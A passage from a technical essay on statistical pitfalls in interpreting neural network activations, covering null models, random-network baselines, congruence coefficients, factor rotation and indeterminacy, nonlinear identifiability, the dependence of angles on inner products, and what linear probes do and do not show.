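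They also measured how well each solution predicted the answers of models left out of the fitting. A second factor improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794, and a fourth by 2,286. The curve flattens after three factors but has no sharp break.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor solution and call the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They treat only "at least two" factors as robust, which seems right. The third factor depends on just two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose abilities correlate at 0.58. Only these two of the eight benchmarks were scored by matching strings in the answers, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The third factor also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, so the two forms of parallel analysis could easily disagree about it, as in the last row of the earlier table.

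The 70% rule would have given three factors, but only just. Two factors explain 69% of the variance and three explain 77%.

### What a null model keeps

The simulated data in parallel analysis are one kind of null model, a version of the data or network that lacks the claimed structure. Each kind keeps some properties of the original and destroys others, so a result that exceeds what one null model produces may not exceed what another produces.

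| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal data | Number of rows and columns | All correlations |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and their correlations | The link between activations and labels |
| Random data with matched covariance | All variances and correlations | Clusters, curved relations, extreme values |
| Randomly rotated activations | The sizes of the eigenvalues | The link between particular directions and what they encode |
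| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Everything learned |

Shuffling labels tests whether a direction or a similarity score has anything to do with its label. It can't help to count factors, because it leaves the correlations among the indicators unchanged. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained language models to arrange sentences the way human brain responses do. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, training raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34. Training towards targets that no longer matched the sentences still reached 0.31, so little of the gain depended on the brain data. By Rahbar's rule for the baseline, a shuffled target scores about k/n against the real one, where k is the number of dimensions in the target and n is the number of sentences. With 128 dimensions and 627 sentences, the baseline is about 0.20.

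The researcher has to shuffle the independent units. Rahbar tested whether steering with one language's grammar direction works less well in more distant languages. Treating the 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent gave p = 0.0006, but shuffling the 17 languages gave p = 0.155. Similarly, someone testing a politeness direction on tokens should shuffle the labels of whole replies.

Random data with matched covariance can't refute a factor model either. Standard confirmatory factor analysis uses only the covariances, so it fits the random data as well as the real data. This null is useful for testing claims that depend on more than covariances. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer questionnaires in the roles of real Lithuanian employees, and scored how closely the answers reproduced the statistics of the human data. The best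 model scored 0.81. A statistical generator with no language model, fitted to the correlations and answer distributions of other employees, scored 0.82. A high score therefore didn't require understanding the employees or the questions.

Random rotation is a useful check for the six probes, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists it among nulls that take little compute. The researcher applies the same random rotation to all the activations, leaves the probes unchanged, and refits the two-factor model. The angles between the probes stay the same, but each probe now reads an arbitrary direction. If the fit and loadings are about the same across many such rotations, they probably come from the angles between the probes.

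### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for how many it ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks can likewise return plausible explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

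In one example, the paper replaces all the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random ones. It then computes the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates every principal component at every layer with whether the review was positive. Several components pass the usual 5% test. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests and acknowledges that correcting would remove these results.

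Some cases are harder because a method does much better than chance on a random network. Probes recover linguistic information from randomised embeddings with high accuracy. Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers. Causal methods, which intervene on a network's parts, have the same problem. In small toy models, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible circuits that explained the same behaviour, including in random networks. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that methods for matching a network to a hypothesised algorithm can also succeed on random networks.

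The remedy the paper proposes is to run the same analysis on B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The paper used 100 in each of three experiments. Linear probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variance the probe predicts)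 of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to 0.38, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. An untrained network turns different words into different activations, so a review full of "terrible" and "boring" will differ from one full of "superb". The structure a probe finds there is real, but it comes from the text. The paper notes that much of the information about parts of speech is likewise in the token embeddings and survives random layers. Comparison with an untrained network therefore tests what training added, but gives little evidence about whether the activations have structure.

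Whether a factor would also appear in an untrained network matters for some claims but not others. A developer can monitor politeness with a direction that would also exist in an untrained network, but to claim that the model has *learned* to organise emotions by valence and arousal, they need to show more than an untrained network would give for the same stories. The emotion team notes that a simple embedding of the stories might give similar axes, which is a reason to run that comparison.

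Giving two models the same text can also inflate the agreement between them. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma's chat version with its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and they concluded that the axes probably exist before that training. But both versions processed the same replies, all generated by the chat version, so some of the agreement may come from the text. Running the same replies through an untrained Gemma would show how much.

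### Comparing two sets of loadings

To check whether a factor recurs in another model or another half of the data, researchers often use Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the loadings of the same indicators on the two factors, it is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Researchers can compare two factors by taking the cosine between their lists of loadings. They commonly treat values of 0.85 and above as a sign that the factors are similar.

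Unlike a correlation, φ doesn't subtract the mean, so two factors with only positive loadings will look similar almost regardless of the pattern of loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a φ of 0.97 with loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, although the order is reversed. Researchers also usually pair up the factors to make φ large, which raises it further.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimated the φ that chance would produce by shuffling the item labels of each language model's loadings 500 times and recomputing φ against the human solution each time.

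| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

On the engagement questionnaire, one model reached a φ of 0.856, which is above the usual threshold, but still didn't beat chance at the 5% level. At least 25 of its 500 shuffled solutions must therefore have scored at least as high. The performance questionnaire has a lower average φ but gives much stronger evidence of shared factors. A φ is almost impossible to interpret without its shuffled baseline, particularly when most loadings have the same sign.

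### Choosing after looking

Researchers usually analyse several layers. Checking ten components at each of twelve layers against a list of human ratings takes 120 tests, and about six will pass at the 5% level by chance. With ratings for 45 emotion words, the best of 120 unrelated components will typically correlate at about 0.4 with the ratings. The emotion team reported correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal, which are too high for a search of that size to plausibly explain. A correlation of 0.45 from the same search would be very weak evidence, because it is close to what chance would produce.

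Selecting indicators has the same effect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 items that best separated strong from weak models. In the other half, the items from AdvBench kept 28% of their apparent discriminating power, and those from HarmBench, another test of harmful requests, kept 38%. Prior assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A researcher who picks the probes with the highest loadings and reports those loadings from the same data should expect a similar drop in new data.

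Researchers can correct for this with held-out data. They divide the prompts at random, use one part to choose the layer, the probes and the number of factors, and then fit the chosen model once to the other part. The split has to keep related rows together, such as tokens from one reply or, when each row is a whole model, closely related models. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, 36 came from the Qwen family, so a random split would test the factors partly on near-copies of models already used to fit them.

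If there are too few rows to split, the researcher can repeat the whole search on each null model and compare the best real result with the best null results. For the 120 components, the researcher would shuffle the ratings, find the highest of the 120 correlations, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The real maximum should exceed at least 95% of the maxima from the shuffled data.

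## What the data can and cannot determine

Even if a two-factor model fits fresh data well and beats every null model, a model with different factors may fit exactly as well. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the factors. Loadings, factor values and angles between directions can all be unidentifiable, even with unlimited data.

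### Rotating the factors

Suppose that confidence and politeness are uncorrelated and that each of the six probes loads 0.8 on its own factor. The implied correlations are then ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Let T be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the factors and satisfies TTᵀ = I. Replacing Λ by ΛT gives

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

so every implied correlation stays the same. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one factor loads 0.57 on all six probes. The other loads 0.57 on the politeness probes and −0.57 on the confidence probes. A researcher might call these two factors "polish" and "deference". That is a different theory of the model, but its fit is identical.

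If the factors may correlate, more solutions fit the data equally well, because any invertible matrix M can replace the loadings Λ by ΛM and the factors ξ by M⁻¹ξ. With m factors, M has m² entries, and fixing each factor's variance at 1 imposes m restrictions. As Peeters notes, the researcher needs at least m² − m further restrictions, which is 2 for two factors and 20 for five.

Fixing some loadings at zero in advance can supply the missing constraints. If C1's loading on politeness is fixed at zero, the second entry of (0.8, 0)M must also be zero, so one off-diagonal entry of M is zero. Fixing P1's loading on confidence at zero makes the other off-diagonal entry zero. Only the sign of each factor is then undetermined.

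The developer's claim sets six loadings to zero, four more than are needed to identify the two factors. Of the 8 degrees of freedom in the earlier test, 4 therefore test whether any two-factor structure fits, and the other 4 test the pattern of zeros. Two zeros alone would be a convention that the data can't contradict. If C1 also responds to politeness, a model with only those two zeros fits just as well, but its "confidence" factor is then the mixture of confidence and politeness that C1 responds to.

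PCA sets the axes by a rule, placing the first along the direction of greatest variance. The plane that the emotion study described by valence and arousal could be described equally well by one axis from gloomy to excited and another from calm to tense. PCA placed the axes near valence and arousal because of how the averages for the study's 171 emotion words were spread, and a different list of words could rotate the axes.

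The shape of the distribution can sometimes determine the rotation of the factors, which covariances cannot. Two independent, uniformly distributed factors fill a square. Rotated by 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner, so an extreme value on one axis means a value near zero on the other. The rotated factors are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the factors independent. According to the review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), it can recover the components that created the data, which factor analysis with normally distributed factors cannot. However, ICA needs independent, non-normal factors, so it would not suit two factors that correlate at −0.3. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity instead, and they also need certain conditions to hold.

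### Factor scores

Knowing the loadings exactly is not enough to determine the factor's values. A developer might want these values to flag the least confident replies. With one factor and three indicators, each reply provides three numbers, but the factor model has four unknowns per reply, namely the factor's value and the part of each indicator that the factor does not explain. Psychologists call this problem factor indeterminacy. Peeters traces it to Wilson's review of a 1927 book by Spearman.

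The best linear estimate of the factor has a squared correlation with it of

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the indicators. For three indicators loading 0.8, S is 3 × 0.64/0.36 = 5.33, and ρ² is 0.842. The estimate has a variance of 0.842, but the model requires the factor to have a variance of 1. To fill the gap, add a random quantity e with a variance of 0.158 that is unrelated to the indicators. The sum meets every requirement of the model: it has the right variance, correlates at 0.8 with each indicator, and leaves unrelated leftovers.

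Subtracting e gives an equally valid version. The two versions correlate at 2ρ² − 1 = 0.842 − 0.158 = 0.684, the lowest correlation possible between two valid versions. They typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on the same reply.

| Indicators | Loading of each | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.684 |
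| 10 | 0.8 | 0.947 | 0.893 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.963 |

If three indicators each load 0.5 on a "confidence" factor, two equally valid versions of that factor can be uncorrelated with each other. Fit statistics cannot reveal this, because both versions imply the same correlations among the indicators.

In the 1980s the statistician Bartholomew argued that this is ordinary uncertainty, which researchers should report as a spread around each score. Peeters agrees with reporting the spread but thinks the problem remains, because the best estimate lacks properties that the factor has in the model. Its variance is too small, and it correlates with the residuals it leaves.

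A network's later layers receive only the activations, so they can't be using a version of confidence that contains a random part unrelated to those activations. The part of confidence that three probes miss may still be elsewhere in the activation, and researchers can look for it there, an option that psychologists lack.

Peeters proves that indeterminacy vanishes as the number of indicators grows to infinity, provided that the number of factors stays finite and each factor keeps a constant share of the indicators. Loadings may be weak, but they must not shrink towards zero relative to the unique variances. The data don't have to be normally distributed.

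If 4,096 neurons each loaded only 0.1 on a factor and their residuals were unrelated, ρ² would be 0.976, and the neurons would determine the factor almost completely. But the residuals are related, because they consist mostly of the network's other features rather than measurement error, and many of those features affect large numbers of neurons. To satisfy the model, the researcher would have to count these features as factors too, and superposition may make them more numerous than the neurons. Using a wider network would not solve the problem, since it would be a different network that probably encodes more features.

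A high ρ² can also be misleading when the probes share a second source of variance. Suppose that thirty probes load 0.8 on confidence and 0.43 on reply length, and that the two are uncorrelated. A one-factor model fits perfectly, with loadings of about 0.91 and a ρ² of 0.993. But the factor it finds is a mixture of confidence and length, and correlates with confidence at only 0.88. Adding more probes of the same kind would not help. The number of linear probes that can add information is also limited, because with 4,096 neurons, every reading after the 4,096th is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

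Peeters suggests a check that researchers could run on neurons. If the factor model holds and the factors are nearly determinate, the inverse of the covariance matrix should be nearly diagonal. A nearly diagonal inverse is necessary for both conditions to hold, but it doesn't prove that they do. There are clearly enough neurons, but they probably fail the requirements that a few factors explain what they share and that this stays true as more neurons are added.

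Indeterminacy is worse for factors of factors. In one of the structures that Hardy and colleagues fitted to benchmark results, a general factor acted through six benchmark factors. That general factor has only six indicators, no matter how many questions the benchmarks contain.

### Nonlinear mixing

So far the factors have entered the indicators linearly. Suppose instead that the data are x = g(z), where z contains independent factors and g can be any one-to-one function. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that no method can then recover the factors from the data alone. With two or more factors, there are infinitely many functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The factors f(z) produce the same data as z through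 a different mixing function, g(f⁻¹(·)).

One such f converts each factor to a percentile, and then to the matching value of a standard normal variable. It rotates the two normal values by 45 degrees, which leaves them independent, and then reverses the conversions. For example, a reply at the 98th percentile for confidence and the 50th for politeness has normal values of about 2 and 0. After the rotation both are 1.41, so the reply is at the 92nd percentile on both new factors. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, so non-normality can't fix the axes as it did in the linear case.

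Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar result for nonlinear ICA in 1999. Independence is too easy to achieve when any function is allowed. For example, the percentile of one measured quantity is always independent of the percentile of a second among cases with the same value of the first, whatever produced the data. Locatello and colleagues connect the two results in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) and say that even infinite data would not help.

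The task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can use. But the researcher has to make assumptions about both the method and the data, and should state them.

A common remedy is an auxiliary variable u, which the researcher observes along with the data. As *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) explains, the factors then need to be independent given u:

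p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × p(z₂ | u) × …

In a time series, u might be the recent past, and for a language model, the topic of the prompt. Suppose confidence and politeness have equal variances in replies about cooking, but confidence has four times the variance of politeness in replies about medicine. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees leaves them uncorrelated for cooking but gives them a correlation of 0.6 for medicine, which rules out the rotation. Ruling out every alternative requires enough values of u that affect the factors differently, and the mixing function must be the same for all of them.

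*ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a more flexible mixing function requires stronger assumptions about the factors. Researchers can also restrict the mixing function; *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) does so with sparsity and needs no auxiliary variable. But many of these models assume as many factors as measured dimensions, so they don't directly cover a claim that two factors organise a layer of thousands of neurons.

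A researcher who trains a nonlinear autoencoder on activations and obtains two independent factors has found one of infinitely many solutions. Confirmatory factor analysis avoids this problem by assuming linearity, so its answers are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Networks with the same outputs

Two networks can behave identically but have different activations. A language model usually computes the probability of the next token y after a text x as

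p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the final activation, g(y) is a vector of output weights for the token, and the sum is over all tokens y′. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of its inverse, leaves the dot products unchanged, and so the outputs too.

Conversely, and more surprisingly, if two models of the same width give identical probabilities for every text and one of them meets a diversity condition, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The condition is that the model's final activations span the whole space, and that the differences between its token vectors do too. This result appears in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025), which builds on a theorem by Roeder and colleagues. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a closely related theorem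 and extends it to output layers with a bias, where the map can be affine, meaning it can include a shift. It also shows that models with nearly equal outputs have nearly linearly related activations, with an error that depends on the output weights.

The diversity condition is mild, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can easily span a few thousand dimensions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Roeder and colleagues that weights that are randomly initialised and then trained have practically no chance of failing the condition exactly.

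Marconato and colleagues also show that when it does fail, some part of the activation has no effect on the output, and a network with the same outputs can distort that part in any way, even nonlinearly. For example, if every token vector is zero in the third coordinate, that coordinate could equal the square of the first, which would bend a flat plane of activations into a curved sheet. Only the part that affects the output is determined up to a linear map.

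Some linear properties, such as parallelism, must therefore hold in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. The vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest" if, in every context, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the corresponding log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest". This condition depends only on the outputs, so models with the same outputs must share the parallelism, but only within the part of the space that affects the output.

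Another is a form of linear probing. Suppose that, in one model, a linear function of the activation for a text predicts how likely the model would be to answer "yes" rather than "no" if the question "Is the text written in English?" followed. If the relevant directions affect the output, such a function exists in every equivalent model.

These theorems cover only the final activation, whereas the emotion team read activations about two thirds of the way through the network. For middle layers, the argument shows that equivalent networks can differ by an affine map, but it doesn't rule out other differences. Another limit is that real models never have exactly equal outputs, and many have different vocabularies.

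Marconato and colleagues also note that researchers often find parallel vectors with PCA, which analyses the whole activation, including the parts that don't affect the output. If those parts were badly distorted, they would dominate the principal components and hide the parallelism. Trained models therefore seem to be more regular than the theorem requires, perhaps because they meet the diversity condition or because training favours simpler solutions.

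Liu and colleagues try to connect activations to the concepts behind the text. They assume that discrete hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. If the text nearly pins down the concepts, and some further regularity conditions hold, then the final activation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) lists the log probability of every combination of concept values. This supports the idea that concepts enter activations linearly, but not a claim about particular factors, because the matrix A mixes the concepts. It also has one column per combination. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, so a layer of 4,096 neurons can't in general recover them all by inverting A.

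### Angles need an inner product

Rescaling a neuron can change the angle between two factors' directions without changing the network's outputs. Developers often call two factors orthogonal when this angle is 90 degrees, as it is for the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a pair of neurons, whose dot product is 0. Tripling the first neuron's values and dividing the next linear layer's weights on that neuron by three leaves the outputs the same, but the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and each has length √10, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 and the angle is about 37 degrees.

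The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying them to give a number, written uᵀGv. The ordinary dot product uses the identity matrix for G. After the rescaling, the two directions are still orthogonal if G has 1/9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. "These factors are orthogonal" is therefore an incomplete claim until the researcher states G and justifies the choice.

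*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should always state which changes to a representation they count as mere redescription. For a claim about what the network computes, these must include every change that the architecture can undo. For example, attention compares tokens through dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. Yao and colleagues show that no inner product stays the same under all of these changes. A method called KeyDiff discards stored tokens whose keys have high cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works, but they do dispute that these cosines explain the computation.

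The same problem affects comparisons between probes and steering vectors. When activations are rescaled, a steering vector scales with them, but a probe's weights must be scaled inversely to give the same readings. If both start as (1, 1), the rescaling above turns the steering vector into (3, 1) and the probe into (1/3, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, although neither has changed what it does.

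Correlations between factors are less sensitive than angles to the scale of the neurons. The developer's figure of −0.3 is the correlation between the probe readings for confidence and politeness across replies. If the neurons are rescaled and the probes are adjusted to match, the readings and their correlation stay the same, but the cosine between the two probe directions can change. Retraining the probes may still change the correlation, because the usual penalty on large weights depends on the scale of the neurons.

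Even with a stated inner product, an angle near 90 degrees may mean little, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. Park and colleagues chose an inner product under which concepts that can vary separately are orthogonal. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues replied that near-orthogonality can arise in high dimensions anyway, and that rescaling the activations to equalise their variance can produce it. These objections matter for the conflicting findings on whether personality traits are orthogonal.

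Yao and colleagues accept that when developers have one particular trained network, its angles are facts about that network. But they say that a researcher who wants to generalise must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

Normalisation layers give a better reason to treat angles as meaningful. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, a quantity proportional to its Euclidean length. Tripling one neuron changes that length, so the next layer cannot undo the change exactly. It can still undo a rotation of all the neurons together, which preserves both length and angles. RMSNorm also multiplies each neuron by a learned gain, so researchers should measure angles before that step. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean over neurons, which further restricts the rotations the next layer can undo.

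RMSNorm and the theorems above would together, in principle, make angles in the final layer identifiable. If two models of the same width have equal outputs, their final activations differ by a linear map. RMSNorm gives all those activations the same length, and a linear map that preserves the length of enough different activations must be a rotation or reflection, which preserves angles.

In practice, normalisation provides only weak protection. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with equal variances, tripling one neuron increases the typical length by only about 0.1%. If the surrounding weights compensate, the network behaves almost exactly as before, but the cosine in the example goes from 0 to 0.8. The same is true of stretching along any direction that carries little of the variance. Normalisation therefore mainly protects angles between directions that account for much of the variance, and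 many concept directions probably do not.

PCA on the covariances of raw neurons gives equivalent results after a rotation of the activations, but not after rescaling a single neuron. Factor analysis of the same neurons can account for rescaling, as Peeters notes, but not for a rotation, because it assigns a unique variance to each neuron. Probe readings avoid both problems, provided the probes change to match the activations, as the table below assumes.

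| Claim | Survives | Does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear factors account for the correlations among six probes | Rotating the factors; any affine change to the activations | Nonlinear changes to the activations |
| One of these factors is confidence, not a mixture | Any affine change to the activations | Rotating the factors, unless zeros fixed in advance prevent it |
| Confidence and politeness readings correlate at −0.3 | Any affine change to the activations | Nonlinear changes to the activations |
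| A linear probe can read off a text's language | Any affine change to the activations | Nonlinear changes to the activations |
| Two differences between activations are parallel | Any affine change to the activations | Nonlinear changes to the activations |
| Two directions are orthogonal | Rotating the activations; rescaling all neurons equally | Rescaling single neurons |
| The first principal component of the activations is valence | Rotating the activations; rescaling all neurons equally | Rescaling single neurons |
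| A steering vector has length 5 | Rotating the activations | Rescaling, even of all neurons equally |
| A factor model fits the raw neurons | Rescaling single neurons | Rotating the activations |

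## When factors are not straight lines

The factor model gives each factor fixed loadings, so one more unit of confidence adds the same vector to any activation. A network could encode confidence differently. A linear probe can be accurate even when the model's assumption is false, although researchers usually cite accurate probes to defend it.

### Three meanings of "linear"

A developer who says that a network represents confidence linearly may mean any of three things:

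- A linear function of the activation recovers confidence.
- The activation moves in a straight line as confidence changes.
- Confidence accounts for much of the activation's variance.

An accurate probe shows only that confidence can be decoded from the network's representations. Factor analysis also assumes that the representations move along a straight line as confidence changes. A researcher who names the first principal component "confidence" further assumes that confidence accounts for a large share of the variance.

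Let z be confidence, normally distributed with a variance of 1. Suppose one neuron's value is z and another's is z². A probe can recover z perfectly from the first neuron, but the activation follows a parabola as z changes. Since z² has a variance of 2 and is uncorrelated with z, a linear function of z accounts for only a third of the activation's variance, even though confidence determines all of it.

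Now suppose one neuron's value is the confidence z, and 99 other neurons vary just as much for unrelated reasons. Confidence can be read from the activation and moves it in a straight line, but it accounts for 1% of the variance.

### What would falsify the hypothesis

In their survey, Lee and colleagues compare several versions of the linear representation hypothesis. They credit the strong and weak versions to Smith (2024), and the next three, which concern pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", to Park and colleagues (2024). They propose the last two themselves.

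| Version | Claim | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All features that a network uses are directions | One feature with another shape |
| Weak | Some features are directions | In practice, nothing |
| Subspace | All pairs for a concept lie in one shared subspace | Pairs that don't |
| Measurement | A linear probe can measure the concept | Failure of every linear probe |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept | Failure of steering |
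| Formation | In a stated model, layer and dataset, some linear readout of a stated feature has an error below a stated tolerance | A larger error for every linear readout |
| Use | Intervening on that representation changes the output to match | Outputs that don't change to match |

The strong version is probably false. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that a small recurrent network stored the position of tokens in concentric layers. Engels and colleagues (2025) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version claims only that some features are linear, so its defenders can always reply that these features were not among them.

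Evidence about one feature may not apply to another. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear relations between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives, apparently because countries and capitals appear together more often in the training text. This is why Lee and colleagues want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their formation version clearly improves on "some features", but it only requires that a factor be readable.

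### What random networks can decode

A wide enough network makes almost any factor readable, even without training, according to Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Each neuron in a random network computes some random function of the input. If a factor depends smoothly enough on the input, it equals a weighted average over all the functions that such neurons could compute. A layer of d neurons is a random sample of those functions, so a weighted sum of the neurons approximates the factor. That weighted sum is a linear probe, and its expected squared error is at most

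kK²R² / d

where k is the number of factors, K limits the size of a neuron's output, and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. Doubling the width halves this limit.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend three further tests. The first, reverse predictivity, predicts the activation f from the factors z instead of the factors from the activation:

R²rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

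W and μ are the best-fitting weights and intercepts, and E is an average over inputs. The result is the share of the activation's variance that the factors predict linearly. It is 1/3 in the parabola example and 0.01 in the example with 100 neurons.

A few factors can't predict most of a high-dimensional activation, so the score needs a ceiling. With r factors, it can't exceed the share of variance in the first r principal components:

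C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λs are the eigenvalues in descending order. For two factors in the emotion study, the ceiling is 0.41, so no pair of ratings, including valence and arousal, could score higher on that table.

Spectral concentration, the second test, measures whether the factors align with the leading components, regardless of how much variance those components have. The researcher keeps the first r components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and computes R²rev, which then equals the average share of each component's variance that the factors predict. The emotion study's correlations with human ratings imply a value of at least about 0.55. That is high, but averaging over stories had already removed most of the competing variation.

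The remaining test is transfer, in which the researcher trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another, such as a different visual style.

Kutluozen and colleagues tried all three in a simulation with two known factors. They passed the factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network, which they either left with random weights or trained to output the factors. They trained some of the networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

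| Network | Forward R² (probe accuracy) | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 from a width of 100 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay, width 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay, width 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Reverse R² can distinguish these networks, but probe accuracy can't. The other two tests worked less well at large widths. The random network's spectral concentration rose to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, and its probes transferred almost as well to factor values outside the training range.

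Weight decay matters because reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires large weights. Penalising large weights therefore pushes the factors into the highest-variance directions. Without the penalty, the network's outputs matched the factors equally well, but a fifth of its variance was unrelated to them. Training puts no such pressure on most networks to represent the particular factors that a researcher has in mind.

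Like angles, reverse R² depends on the scale of the neurons. In the example with 100 neurons, multiplying the confidence neuron by ten raises its share of the variance from 1% to about 50%, even if the next layer compensates exactly.

### Pretrained vision models

For a test on real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the factors were their twelve position coordinates. The table gives the results for DINOv3-B/16, an image model, and for the same architecture with random weights.

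| Measure | Pretrained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when probes transfer between styles | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly added structure related to the positions, much more than the forward scores suggest. All six pretrained transformers had a higher reverse R² than their random versions, but the positions still explained less than a third of the variance that twelve factors could have explained. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so the positions could be decoded more accurately from the larger models but explained less of their variance.

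On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, and the random ones 7% to 11%. Results on simple images were less consistent. On dSprites, a dataset of single shapes on a plain background, random DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained version only 0.09. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such images, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network learned the factors in training, though a low score can still rule out the claim that the factors dominate.

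A network with a low score may still encode the factor faithfully on a curve, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. The days of the week are a good example.

### The weekday circle

If the seven days of the week lie at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, their coordinates are cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
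|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

If each day is equally common, both coordinates have a variance of 0.5 and their correlation is zero. Suppose a researcher has three noisy probes for each coordinate, all with loadings of 0.8. Probes of the same coordinate correlate at 0.64 and probes of different coordinates at zero, so a model with two uncorrelated factors fits perfectly. The researcher might call the first factor "start of the week" and the second "working week against weekend". Both names would be reasonable, even though a single variable, the day, determines both factors.

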